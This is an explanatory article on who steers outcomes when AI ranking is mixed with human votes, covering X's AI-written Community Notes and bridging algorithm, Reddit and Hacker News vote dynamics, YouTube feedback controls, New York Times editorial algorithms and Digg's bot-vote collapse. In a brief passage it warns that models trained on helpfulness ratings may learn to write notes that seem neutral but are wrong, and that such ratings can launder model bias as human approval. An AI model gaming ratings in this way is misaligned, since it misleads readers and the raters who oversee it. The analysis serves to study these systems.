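# Mixing AI ranking with human votes: who steers the outcome

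## What does it mean to mix AI ranking with human votes?

Many online systems split a decision between a model and a crowd. In AI ranking, the model scores, filters, orders or drafts the items that people then see and vote on. A vote is one person's recorded judgement of one item, such as an upvote on a news story, a helpfulness rating or a label in a data set. Some news sites work this way, and so do projects in which crowds label data with a model's help. Another example is Community Notes, the programme on the social network X in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. It can be hard to tell how much the votes decided in these systems, because the model often affects the outcome both before the first vote and after the last.

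The running example is a post on X from June 2026. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, an account claimed that a batch of 24,000 newly counted votes held none for Spencer Pratt, the conservative challenger. The post drew 4.6 million views. The claim was false and came from a screenshot taken between two updates to the Associated Press's automated results feed. As DiResta (2026) explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the feed loaded new totals for one group of candidates and, sixty seconds later, for the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

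Whether readers would find a correction under that post depended on five stages: which items became candidates, which candidates people saw and in what order, who voted, how the system combined the votes, and how the votes trained the next model.

### From a post to a public note

Before anyone can vote, someone or something has to pick a post and write a note. People can do both. X users can also request a note, either with a button or by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. When Community Notes piloted the button, it limited each account to five requests a day at first, but the limit could rise if the requests led to helpful notes.

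AI programs have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how user requests steer them. X sorts posts into four feeds. The smallest includes only posts with several explicit requests, and averaged 428 posts a day in June 2026. The largest includes any post with at least one indirect sign of doubt, and took in about 24,000 a day. The busiest AI writer, X's own Community Writer, then uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a publicly displayed note. This model lets through about one in six posts from the largest feed. Two versions of Grok draft notes for the remaining posts, another model picks the best draft from each version, and further models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, all before raters see any of them.

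Other set-ups give people a larger part in the drafting. DiResta also runs an AI note writer for election rumours and approves its submissions by hand before they go out for rating (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft, people rate it and suggest changes, and the system then determines whether a new version should include the suggestions. The Pratt rumour, at least, had plenty of candidate notes. By June 10, writers had put 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Of the 51 notes that debunked it, AI bots wrote 13 and people wrote the rest.

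Exposure, the number of people who see an item and so can vote on it, comes next. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), any rater on X can see a proposed note under its post, but the app also shows some notes to raters directly and leaves others for them to find. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, a guide page from around 2024–25, lists what helped a note get into a tab of ten posts: a recent post, many predicted likes and reposts, an author with a good record, and a good score from the first raters. Alerts went to contributors at random. Meta runs a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Community Notes* page describes a rating feed that favours recent and viral posts and may give more prominence to notes that contributors already agree are helpful. Early votes therefore help determine how many later votes a note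 receives.

A model can also stop a note from being shown to more raters. The Community Writer checks the ratings on its own notes every minute, and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if a model predicts that it is unlikely to be approved. Human judgement goes into that prediction, but nobody else can rate the note once it is withdrawn.

Written rules partly determine who votes. X admits people whose accounts are at least six months old, with a verified phone number and no recent violations of its policies. Meta has similar conditions and counts a person's ratings only once they have submitted ten. Neither programme gives AI a vote, though other systems do, and a system could also use a model to choose which people to ask. Far more people qualify than rate any particular note. As DiResta points out, raters come largely from those who saw the post, so whatever spreads the post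 also affects who votes on its correction.

Then the system has to turn ratings into a decision. X uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core equation, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

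Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how much more generous or severe this user is than the average rater. The product fᵤ · fₙ is high when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The note's own helpfulness score, iₙ, is what remains after accounting for these other terms, and a note is shown publicly only if its iₙ is high.

Suppose 30 raters from one camp and 10 from another rate a note. If all 30 approve and all 10 object, three quarters of the raters approve, but viewpoint explains the whole pattern, so iₙ stays low. If 20 of the 30 and 7 of the 10 approve, the overall share is smaller, but viewpoint explains almost none of it, so iₙ is higher. A note also needs about ten ratings before it can be labelled Helpful and shown to everyone. The equation includes neither the note's text nor whether the note is true.

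The 60 Pratt notes did not get past this stage. They had plenty of ratings, but an outside tracker classified nearly all the notes as having no consensus, and none became Helpful.

After that, the votes become training data. In one version, which Li and colleagues call "reinforcement learning from community feedback", a model learns to predict how different types of users would rate a draft. The system combines those predictions into an expected iₙ, and the writing model learns to produce drafts that score well. Miller and colleagues describe related methods already in use at X. One of the two Grok writers and a model that rejects drafts have both had extra training on what people previously found helpful. At this stage, the developers choose which of people's judgements count as success.

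The model that picks posts for the Community Writer learns from whether each post received a Helpful note. A post like the Pratt one, whose accurate notes ended in deadlock, is therefore recorded the same way as a post that needed no correction. From that record, the model would learn to pass over similar rumours, although other signals, such as the number of views, could still lead it to pick them.

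### Three ways to divide the work

On X, the AI chooses whether to propose a note on the Pratt post, but only human raters can get the note displayed. Li and colleagues treat this as a matter of principle, holding that trust in the programme depends on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them.

An AI can also vote alongside people, with its rating included in the same calculation as theirs. For example, three people and a model might each score a sentence's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the system averages the scores. If the people give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the model gives 0.9, the model's score raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6.

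People can also vote only where the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind to check facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater judges each sentence fifty times. The system discards malformed answers, takes the most common verdict, and uses the share of remaining answers that agree with it as the confidence. If the confidence is above 0.62, the AI's verdict stands; otherwise, people vote on the sentence and the majority decides. Of 1,918 sentences, 280 went to people.

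Jain and colleagues use the word "hybridization" for both averaging and routing by confidence, since each combines separate human and AI ratings. But the choice between them affects who controls the outcome. Averaging lets both humans and the AI influence every item, while routing assigns each item to one or the other based on the AI's own confidence.

### Formal weight and effective influence

Formal weight is the share of the decision that the rules give to a side. In the averaging example, the model has a quarter of the weight and the three people have the rest. The AI writers on X have none. Weights can also differ among people. The Community Notes contributor guide describes giving some raters more weight than others based on helpfulness scores.

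Effective influence is how much the outcome would change if that side had judged differently. A side can have formal weight but no effective influence, and a standard example is Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community. From 1958 to 1972, the Community's Council of Ministers gave four votes each to Germany, France and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other supporters held exactly 11. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11, and Luxembourg's one seventeenth of the formal weight gave it no effective influence on these proposals.

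*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) sets out the limits of this example. Where the treaty did not require a Commission proposal, a decision also needed the support of four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had the 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands, so it could help shape a common position among the three, and a count of its own votes does not include that influence. Influence therefore depends on the whole procedure, including what happens before the vote.

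The reverse case, influence without weight, matters more for AI ranking. Suppose a model skips a misleading post and nobody else writes a note, so raters have nothing to approve. If the model had written a sound note, they might have approved it for display. The model's formal weight is zero either way, but its choice can determine whether the post gets a note.

When people vote only on uncertain items, their influence can also be smaller than the share of items they decide. In the DeepMind system, people decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences, about 15 per cent. Their influence on the labels was smaller than that, because a human verdict changes a label only when it differs from the one the AI would have given. Measuring influence therefore always means comparing the actual result with what would have happened without it.

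### Bias, correction and laundering

To judge whether this influence is good, it helps to distinguish random errors, which fall in all directions, from model bias, which is systematic error in one direction. For example, a model might wrongly reject ten of a hundred sound notes, where half of the hundred concern one party and half another. If five of the rejected notes concern each party, the errors show no party bias. If all ten concern the same party, they do, even though the model's accuracy is the same. Asking the model the same question fifty times and combining the answers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all fifty answers share.

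In the Pratt episode, X's collaborative tool made a mistake that could be either an isolated error or bias. On one of the viral posts, the tool at first checked whether the screenshot was genuine, not whether the claim was true, so it drafted a note that backed the rumour. This would be bias if the tool did the same whenever a genuine screenshot carried a false claim, because its mistakes would then regularly favour the rumour.

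Correction happens when a vote overturns a model's error or reduces its bias in the final result. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes with obvious mistakes, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", and human raters kept them from public display. The tool's mistaken Pratt note was never displayed either, but voters deserve less credit for that because the 51 accurate notes weren't displayed either.

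Laundering is the opposite outcome, in which the model's bias survives the vote and the result then counts as the voters' judgement. This can happen even when voters are careful. Suppose a model drafts notes mainly on false posts by one party's politicians and overlooks equally false posts by the other's. Every note is accurate, and raters rightly approve each one. One party now appears in the public record to mislead far more often, with human approval on every note. The bias lies in which notes were never written, and raters had no chance to vote on those.

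Bias can also pass through the votes. Li and colleagues warn that models trained to earn high helpfulness scores may become good at writing notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. If raters approve such notes, their approval goes back into training as evidence of quality, and the next model is more likely to write the same way.

People have biases too, so more human influence is not always better. DiResta sees the Pratt deadlock as partisan, since a camp that badly wants to believe a claim can block the correction by refusing to accept it. The ratings don't show raters' motives, but lack of evidence is a poor explanation for the deadlock, because the county's own records contradicted the rumour and a federal prosecutor appointed under Trump publicly called it false.

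The rules can also subtly influence how people vote. Since September 2022, X has scored contributors on whether their ratings match a note's eventual status, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that this may push people to rate as they expect the majority to rate. If they do, the number of votes overstates how much independent judgement went into the result.

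In the Pratt case, people already had all the formal voting weight, yet the accurate notes stayed hidden. An AI with a vote might have helped, or it might have repeated the drafting tool's early mistake. Giving people more influence improves the result when they are right more often than the model on the items being ranked, or when people and the model at least tend to make different mistakes.

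## On news sites that rank by votes, how much do the votes decide?

Hacker News, a site for links about programming and technology, gives votes nearly all the formal weight in its ranking. So does Reddit, which sorts links into topic communities called subreddits. People submit links, others vote on them, and a short formula turns the votes into a ranking. The basic formulas don't need a model to judge the stories, so the two sites show how much ranking can change a result without AI.

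### How rank brings views and views bring votes

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula behind Hacker News's main ranking in 2014:

score = penalties × (u − 1)^0.8 / (age + 2)^1.8

Here u is the number of upvotes, and age is the time since submission in hours. A new story can rise with only a few votes if it gets them quickly. Suppose one story has 50 upvotes after ten hours and another has 3 after half an hour. Without penalties, the newer story ranks higher, with a score of 0.33 against 0.26. If neither gets another vote in the next two hours, the older story moves ahead, with 0.19 against 0.12. Two more upvotes in that time would have kept the newer story ahead.

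Penalties let Hacker News's operators push down stories they consider lightweight or controversial. The site did not publish the details of these penalties, though Stoddard judged that they made little difference in most cases.

Reddit ranked posts within a subreddit by the logarithm of their net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), minus an amount that grew with the post's age. Going from 1 net vote to 10 lifted a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so each of the first few votes moved a post much further than a later vote did.

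Neither formula corrects for exposure. A story near the top gets more views and therefore more votes, which help keep it there. This loop depends on position bias, people's tendency to pay more attention to items higher in a list. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) measured this bias in *Consumers and Curators*, using a browser extension that recorded 309 volunteers' activity on Reddit for a year. The volunteers were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

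Part of that gap may exist because better posts rise to the top. But interest fell sharply between the 25th and 26th posts, where Reddit's page ended, and neighbouring posts are unlikely to differ that much in quality. Stoddard estimated a similar drop on Hacker News between the 30th and 31st stories, also at a page break.

To see how much a story's starting place matters, Stoddard compared stories that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. Their scores were about the same, so each story's starting place depended mainly on how strong the competition was when it entered. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

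This was not a randomised experiment, and the time of day could affect both the competition and the number of readers, but the advantage remained when Stoddard controlled for the time and day of submission. Some stories still recovered from a bad start. Those on the second page had a median of 5 upvotes but a mean of 20, so a few must have done very well.

### The same contest with different early votes

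A real front page runs only once, so nobody can see how it would have looked with different early votes. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts worked around this in 2006 with an artificial music market that ran several times in parallel. As Stoddard describes it, visitors to a website could listen to songs by unknown artists and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine "worlds". In eight of them, it ranked the songs by their downloads so far in that world and displayed the counts. In the ninth, it shuffled the songs for every visitor and hid the counts, which gave a measure of each song's appeal unaffected by its rank.

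Every world had the same songs and visitors were assigned at random, yet the rankings differed greatly. A song with the largest share of downloads in one world could be largely ignored in another. Appeal still mattered, since songs that did well in the ninth world were more popular on average in the others. But only the best and worst songs had fairly predictable results. The results for the rest depended a lot on which songs the first visitors happened to download.

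Krumme and colleagues later used the same data to find out where the distortion came from. Other people's downloads affected which songs a visitor chose to play, but not whether the visitor downloaded a song after hearing it. In this market, then, the ranking distorted the result by influencing which songs people judged, even though their judgements stayed independent.

False information can also start the loop. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a follow-up in which Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking. Over time, the items falsely ranked as popular became popular.

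### What one extra vote does

Glenski and Weninger tested how early votes affect posts on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers removed their own vote from the total.

Across 93,019 posts, one upvote from the program raised the final score by 11.02 per cent on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5.15 per cent. An upvoted post was also 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000 than one the program left alone, though very few of either did. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so the averages depend heavily on a few high-scoring posts. The timing of the vote made little difference to posts, even when the program waited an hour to vote.

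One vote could lead to others in two ways. People might copy the score they see, or the vote might lift the post to a place where more people see it. Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains most of the effect on posts. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually gain points. But they did not measure views, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

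In a parallel experiment on 96,486 comments, an upvote did not significantly raise the average score, but a downvote cut it by 37.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that a single downvote was sometimes enough to push a new comment out of view, because Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post by default.

Copying probably plays a part too. In an earlier experiment, Muchnik and colleagues added votes to comments on a smaller site that listed the newest comments first. An upvote could not move a comment up the list, but it still significantly raised the comment's final score. A downvote had little effect. An early vote can therefore influence later voters even when it doesn't change a comment's rank.

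An average gain of 11 per cent is small compared with the sevenfold gap between the first and second pages of Hacker News. The two studies measured different things on different sites, but both results make sense if most single votes have little effect and a few move an item past a point where its audience grows sharply.

### How well popularity tracks quality

If early luck matters this much, the stories at the top might be little better than the ones below them. Stoddard tested this by estimating each story's quality, defined as the score it would get if every story were shown to the same number of people, with no vote counts or comment counts to influence them. The estimate came from watching the same stories at ten-minute intervals as they moved up and down the page. For each interval, the model predicted the number of new votes on story *i* from this equation:

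expected votes = exp(qᵢ + p + a · age + b · log S)

Here qᵢ is the story's quality and p is the effect of its current position. The other two terms account for the story's age and the influence of its displayed score, S. If a story in 40th place gathers votes faster than is usual for that position, the model rates its quality as high, even if it has few votes in total.

Stoddard could check the method against the music market, where downloads in the ninth world already provided a measure of each song's appeal. Using only data from the eight ranked worlds, the model predicted too few downloads in the ninth but got the songs' relative popularity about right.

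On Hacker News, the correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the stories identically. Across five subreddits, it ranged from 0.54 for world news to 0.75 for a forum of surprising facts. In the music market, it was 0.57. Stories of similar quality could still end up with very different scores, but mediocre ones rarely became the biggest hits.

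Readers on Hacker News seem to have corrected some of the ranking's mistakes. The correlation between a story's quality and its number of views was only 0.49, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 on Reddit. Hacker News has no downvote for stories, so weak ones could stay in view for longer. But many people who saw them chose not to upvote them, so their votes did not rise in proportion to their views.

The high correlations apply only to stories that had already received some attention. During the study, people submitted about 5,000 stories to Hacker News, but only about 1,500 ever reached the main ranking. The rest disappeared too quickly for Stoddard to estimate their quality.

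Some of the lost items probably deserved more attention. Gilbert found in 2013 that more than half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted before and ignored. Stoddard looked at videos submitted to Reddit in 2012 that became popular there and had more than a million views on YouTube, and found that 41 per cent had failed on their first submission. These images and videos became popular after people posted them again, which gave them a new set of first voters. There is less time to repost breaking news before it goes out of date.

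Few people take part in that first round. The volunteers in the browsing study changed the default order on 3 per cent of page loads, and about two thirds of the time they switched to the newest posts. About half of them voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions. The sample was small and self-selected, so the exact shares may not hold for Reddit as a whole, but they suggest that a small minority decides which posts everyone else sees and can vote on.

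Even a high correlation shows only that the ranking matches what voters like. Stoddard's definition of quality doesn't include accuracy, so a false story that appeals to most readers counts as a good one. Voters also often judge a story without opening it. Glenski and colleagues found that volunteers voted on 73 per cent of 41,540 posts before opening either the content or the comments. The title and thumbnail may be enough to judge a joke or a picture, but such a vote on a news report is mostly a judgement of the headline.

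Showing every item to the same number of people would remove much of the luck. Lerman and Hogg compared ranking methods in an experiment. According to Glenski and Weninger's summary, random order produced the least biased ratings but could show people a lot of dull material. Ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew.

### When a model orders the feed

On YouTube, a model chooses recommendations for each viewer, so a vote does not move a video up or down a shared list. An explicit judgement such as "dislike" is only one of the signals available to the model. Becca Ricks, a researcher at Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, told Engadget in *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations* that platforms rely heavily on data they collect passively. They infer what people want from their behaviour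 when they could ask them directly.

*Does this button work?*, a 2022 Mozilla study by Ricks and colleagues, measured how much users' explicit feedback affects YouTube's recommendations. It used recommendation data that 22,722 people shared through a browser extension. According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, a news article about the audit, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When someone clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, none. The control group showed what YouTube would have recommended without the feedback.

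Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the person had rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the resemblance. The four kinds of feedback prevented these shares of bad recommendations:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
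| Not interested | 11% |

Deleting a video from one's watch history had more than twice the effect of disliking it. That fits Ricks's point, since it suggests that the model gave more weight to what people had watched than to what they said about it. The most effective control applied to a whole channel, whereas a dislike applies to one video.

YouTube rejected the findings, saying Mozilla had ignored how the controls work. The objection is partly fair, because a person who blocks one channel has not asked YouTube to hide similar videos from every other channel, yet Mozilla would count those videos as failures. The audit still shows that people who wanted less of a certain kind of video had no button that would stop most of it, though it doesn't show that the buttons were broken. The numbers describe YouTube's system in 2022. They cover each person's own feed, so they don't measure how one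 viewer's dislike affects what others see.

### Editors inside the algorithm

A newsroom can give a few people much stronger control over what a model shows. In Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the Times, describes how the newspaper does this. The Times publishes more than 250 stories a day, and its home page has room for 50 to 60. By October 2024, algorithms helped fill nearly half of the page.

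Editors first choose a pool of eligible stories for a section of the page, or set rules that select them automatically. An algorithm called a contextual bandit then ranks the pool. It learns which stories engage readers and can adjust the order to a reader's location or reading history. Finally, the system applies rules agreed with the newsroom, such as moving down stories the reader has already read.

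Editors can influence all three steps. They control the pool, and they can assign each story a rank for the system to combine with the bandit's results. In another version, the system estimates a story's importance from how long editors have kept it in a prominent place. After the ranking, editors can pin a story to the top for every reader. They can also "boost" a story so that it starts at the top and moves down at a speed they set, until the bandit takes over.

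Editors also worried that the algorithm would bury some stories before readers could see them, much as early votes can on Hacker News. The Times therefore introduced exposure minimums, which guarantee every story a certain number of appearances before the bandit decides its place. Higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, so the Times sets them partly through A/B tests, which show different readers different versions of the page. As a result, readers' behaviour shapes both the ranking and how far editors can depart from it.

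For a while, editors and reporters also had trouble seeing what the algorithm did. The page hid stories a visitor had already read, so journalists, who had read their own stories, could not tell whether other people were seeing them. The team built a browser extension that let editors preview the different versions of the page and see every story in each pool.

Yang reports that the main algorithmic section, which became permanent in spring 2024, raised engagement and cut the number of daily updates by a third. Yang doesn't report how often the editors' ranks changed the order readers saw. The editors can clearly overrule the algorithm, at least where they pin a story, but it is unclear how much they influence the rest of the page.

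### Digg and votes cast by bots

All of the vote-based systems above assume that votes come from people. Digg, which began in 2004 and helped popularize user-ranked news, found in 2026 that it could not rely on this. Its founder, Kevin Rose, had bought the site back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. IBTimes UK's *Old Internet Hero Digg Reawakens, Betting on AI to Win Users Back* (2026) quotes the January 14 launch post, which promised discovery "built by communities, not by algorithms". The public beta closed on March 14, according to TechSpot (2026).

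9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes Justin Mezzell, then Digg's chief executive, on why the site closed. He said spammers noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, and automated accounts, some run by sophisticated AI agents, arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside services, but still could not trust the votes and comments. Bots may not have been the only problem, since TechSpot reports that Digg also underestimated how hard it would be to draw users away from established sites such as Reddit.

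Automated voting was possible long before AI agents. Glenski and Weninger's program cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit in 2013 and 2014, and their regular checks found no sign that Reddit had blocked it. The program spread its votes at random, which made it harder to spot than a campaign for one website would be.

Their results also show why deleting fake votes later isn't enough. The 11 per cent gain excludes the researchers' own vote, so all of it came from other accounts. A bot's early vote can bring a post to more real people, who may then vote for it too. Even if the site later finds the bot and cancels its vote, the post keeps the votes from those people.

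Later in 2026, Rose took over as chief executive and relaunched Digg as an aggregator of news about AI. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the new site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media. Digg built the list from X's social graph, the network of connections between accounts, and put OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the top. Rose planned to add other topics.

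A spammer can create thousands of accounts far more easily than get onto a list of 1,000 prominent people. But the change moves influence from anyone who signs up to the people on the list and whoever designs the selection. Rose did not explain how the new site would keep bots out. Even if no bots make the list, they can still try to affect what its members see and discuss on X.

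## Who decides which Community Notes appear now that AI writes half of them?

On Hacker News and Reddit, an upvote helps a story no matter who casts it. Community Notes gives a note much less credit when approval comes from only one side, which makes it harder for a single group to decide the outcome. Only people can vote on notes, but since September 2025 AI programs have written a growing share of them. In June 2026, a program run by X itself wrote 52 per cent of the notes rated Helpful.

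### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Twitter (now X) started the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84 per cent of its raters to call it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch* that a large group may still approve a misleading note because it fits what they already believe. They replaced this rule with the bridging algorithm, which predicts each rating from the overall average (μ), the rater's generosity (iᵤ), the note's helpfulness score (iₙ) and the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's (fᵤ · fₙ).

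A recommendation system normally uses the whole prediction to show each person what they are likely to enjoy. Birdwatch had to make one decision for everybody, so it used only iₙ, the part of a note's appeal that doesn't depend on who rates it.

Nobody tells the system which camp a rater belongs to. It has a table of who rated which note, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, and most of the table is empty. It starts with rough values for all the terms and keeps adjusting them to make this total as small as possible:

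Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part grows as the predictions get less accurate. The rest penalizes large values, which keeps a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty on a note's score is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so when either could explain a pattern of votes, the system mostly attributes the pattern to viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues chose this setting because they considered showing a bad note worse than leaving a good one hidden.

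Suppose 50 people rate two notes. Forty-five belong to a camp with viewpoint +1 and five to a camp with viewpoint −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.3 and give every rater average generosity.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 45 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
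| Note's score, iₙ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result under the 84% rule | displayed | hidden |
| Result under the bridging algorithm | hidden | displayed |

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, read each note's score as the average of what is left of its ratings after subtracting everything the other terms explain. For the first note, an approval from the larger camp leaves 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, and a rejection from the smaller camp leaves 0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. For the second note, viewpoint explains nothing, so each approval leaves 0.7 and each rejection leaves −0.3, for an average of 0.5.

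In the 2022 version, a note became Helpful with a score of 0.40 or above and Not Helpful at −0.08 or below. Anything in between received the label "needs more ratings". That label is misleading for the first note in the example, because another thousand ratings split the same way would leave its score at 0.2.

The number of ratings does matter for a note that both camps like. The penalty moves every score towards zero, and it has more effect when there are few ratings. In Goyal and colleagues' version of the average, the system adds a fixed number to the count of ratings before dividing. If that number were 2, the second note would score 0.48 with 50 ratings but only 0.36 with 5, even if the raters liked it just as much. With 5 ratings, it would stay hidden until more people rated it.

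Some ratings don't count in the final calculation. In the 2022 version, the system scored all the notes once, then compared each person's early ratings with the provisional results. It dropped anyone who agreed with those results less than 66 per cent of the time and anyone with a poor record as a note writer. Then it scored the notes again. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. To stop people from copying the outcome, the check used only the first five ratings on a note, from its first 48 hours. The Community Notes guide from around 2024 still describes a filter for raters with low scores, and newcomers had to rate ten notes before their ratings could count.

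Goyal and colleagues see two weaknesses in how the formula treats the remaining raters. After accounting for viewpoint, it gives each rater the same influence on a note's score, including people whose ratings are mostly noise. It also treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes for it to estimate their viewpoint, although approval from neutral raters counts most. The researchers propose giving more influence to people whose ratings track quality after adjusting for viewpoint. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the standard one to estimate the quality of widely seen notes as accurately. But they had no independent measure of note quality, so the test measured how fast the scores settled, not whether the notes were true.

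The evidence that bridging improves on the 84 per cent rule comes from Twitter's own surveys. In December 2021, the company showed users misleading tweets with or without a note. Notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule made people 22 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41 per cent for notes chosen by bridging. Republicans also found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. A larger survey in April 2022 found an effect of 26 per cent for bridging, but it didn't test the 84 per cent rule.

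### How an AI program gets to write notes

X announced the AI writers on July 1, 2025. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes the slogan: "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." The first writer joined that September. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass an admission test before human raters see its notes.

Miller and colleagues describe the admission test, which covers the program's 50 most recent notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and a classifier must clear at least 98 per cent of harassment and abuse. The last check uses a model called ClaimOpinion to predict whether people will think a note answers the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 per cent of the program's notes must score above the bottom fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30 per cent may score as low as the bottom twentieth. Nobody votes on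 whether to admit a writer, but people's past ratings influence the decision because ClaimOpinion was trained on them.

The test excluded few of the accounts that attempted it. Of the 65 that began, 5 failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never submitted the required 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing. The other 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those accounts were still active.

The quotas matter more, because they tie a writer's output to its results with human raters. X calculates a hit rate for each writer:

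hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit the maximum of 500. The limit drops to five a day if three of the writer's last five notes with a verdict are Not Helpful, and to two if eight of the last ten are. Those hit rates are well above what people usually achieve. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4 per cent are Helpful and 9.0 per cent are Not Helpful, and the difference is a hit rate of 1.4 per cent. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

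A writer with a good record also gets access to larger feeds of posts. To go beyond the smallest feed, a writer needs at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5 per cent, and no more than 10 per cent of its notes rated Not Helpful. For the largest feed, its Helpful notes over the previous 90 days must outnumber its Not Helpful ones by at least 100. Posts also reach the larger feeds sooner. The median post was about three hours old in the largest feed, compared with ten hours in the smallest.

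Under these rules, human votes on one note also affect how many notes a program can write afterwards. But the rules can also penalise programs for writing about contested posts, because a note with at least ten ratings and no agreement counts in the denominator of the hit rate, however accurate it is. Suppose a writer has 20 Helpful notes out of 100 and none rated Not Helpful, which allows it 500 notes a day. If it then writes 25 accurate notes on rumours like the one about Spencer Pratt, and each gets at least ten ratings but no agreement, its hit rate falls to 16 per cent and its daily limit to about 260. A developer who wants to keep a high limit therefore has a reason to avoid the posts on which people disagree most.

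### How the Community Writer works

X's own program, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface as the others and is subject to the same admission test and quotas. X runs it under several accounts and has released the code.

The model picks posts based on how much attention they are getting, their topic, who wrote them, and whether that author has received notes before. A note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so the model learns to drop posts that too few people will see.

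Two models draft notes. Grok 4.20 works from long instructions about what makes a good note, while the specially trained CN Grok needs only short ones. Both can search the web and X, and either can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or the sources are inadequate. Each produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion chooses among them.

The drafts next go through models that Miller and colleagues call rejectors. One predicts whether raters will approve the note, and applies a looser standard when more users have requested a note. Another compares the draft with the program's 100 most recent Helpful notes and 100 recent failures, to avoid repeating mistakes. If the post includes a picture or video, a third checks screenshots of the cited pages. For example, if the draft claims that a photo comes from an earlier event, the source must show the same photo. The program can also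 revise a published note after one hour and again after three, and a fourth rejector blocks revisions that change too little to be worth people's time.

The model that withdraws weak notes counts helpful and unhelpful ratings separately for raters on each side and in the middle, along with the reasons they gave. It applies its normal threshold to notes with five or more ratings. When a note has only three or four, the model must be highly confident that the note will fail before withdrawing it, and is in effect predicting the remaining votes.

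Miller and colleagues defend this as a way to save volunteers' scarce time. Of the notes that had no verdict in June 2026, 54 per cent had fewer than ten ratings, so they never had a realistic chance of becoming Helpful. The ratings they received could have gone to better notes. But some notes that would have recovered disappear before enough people have seen them.

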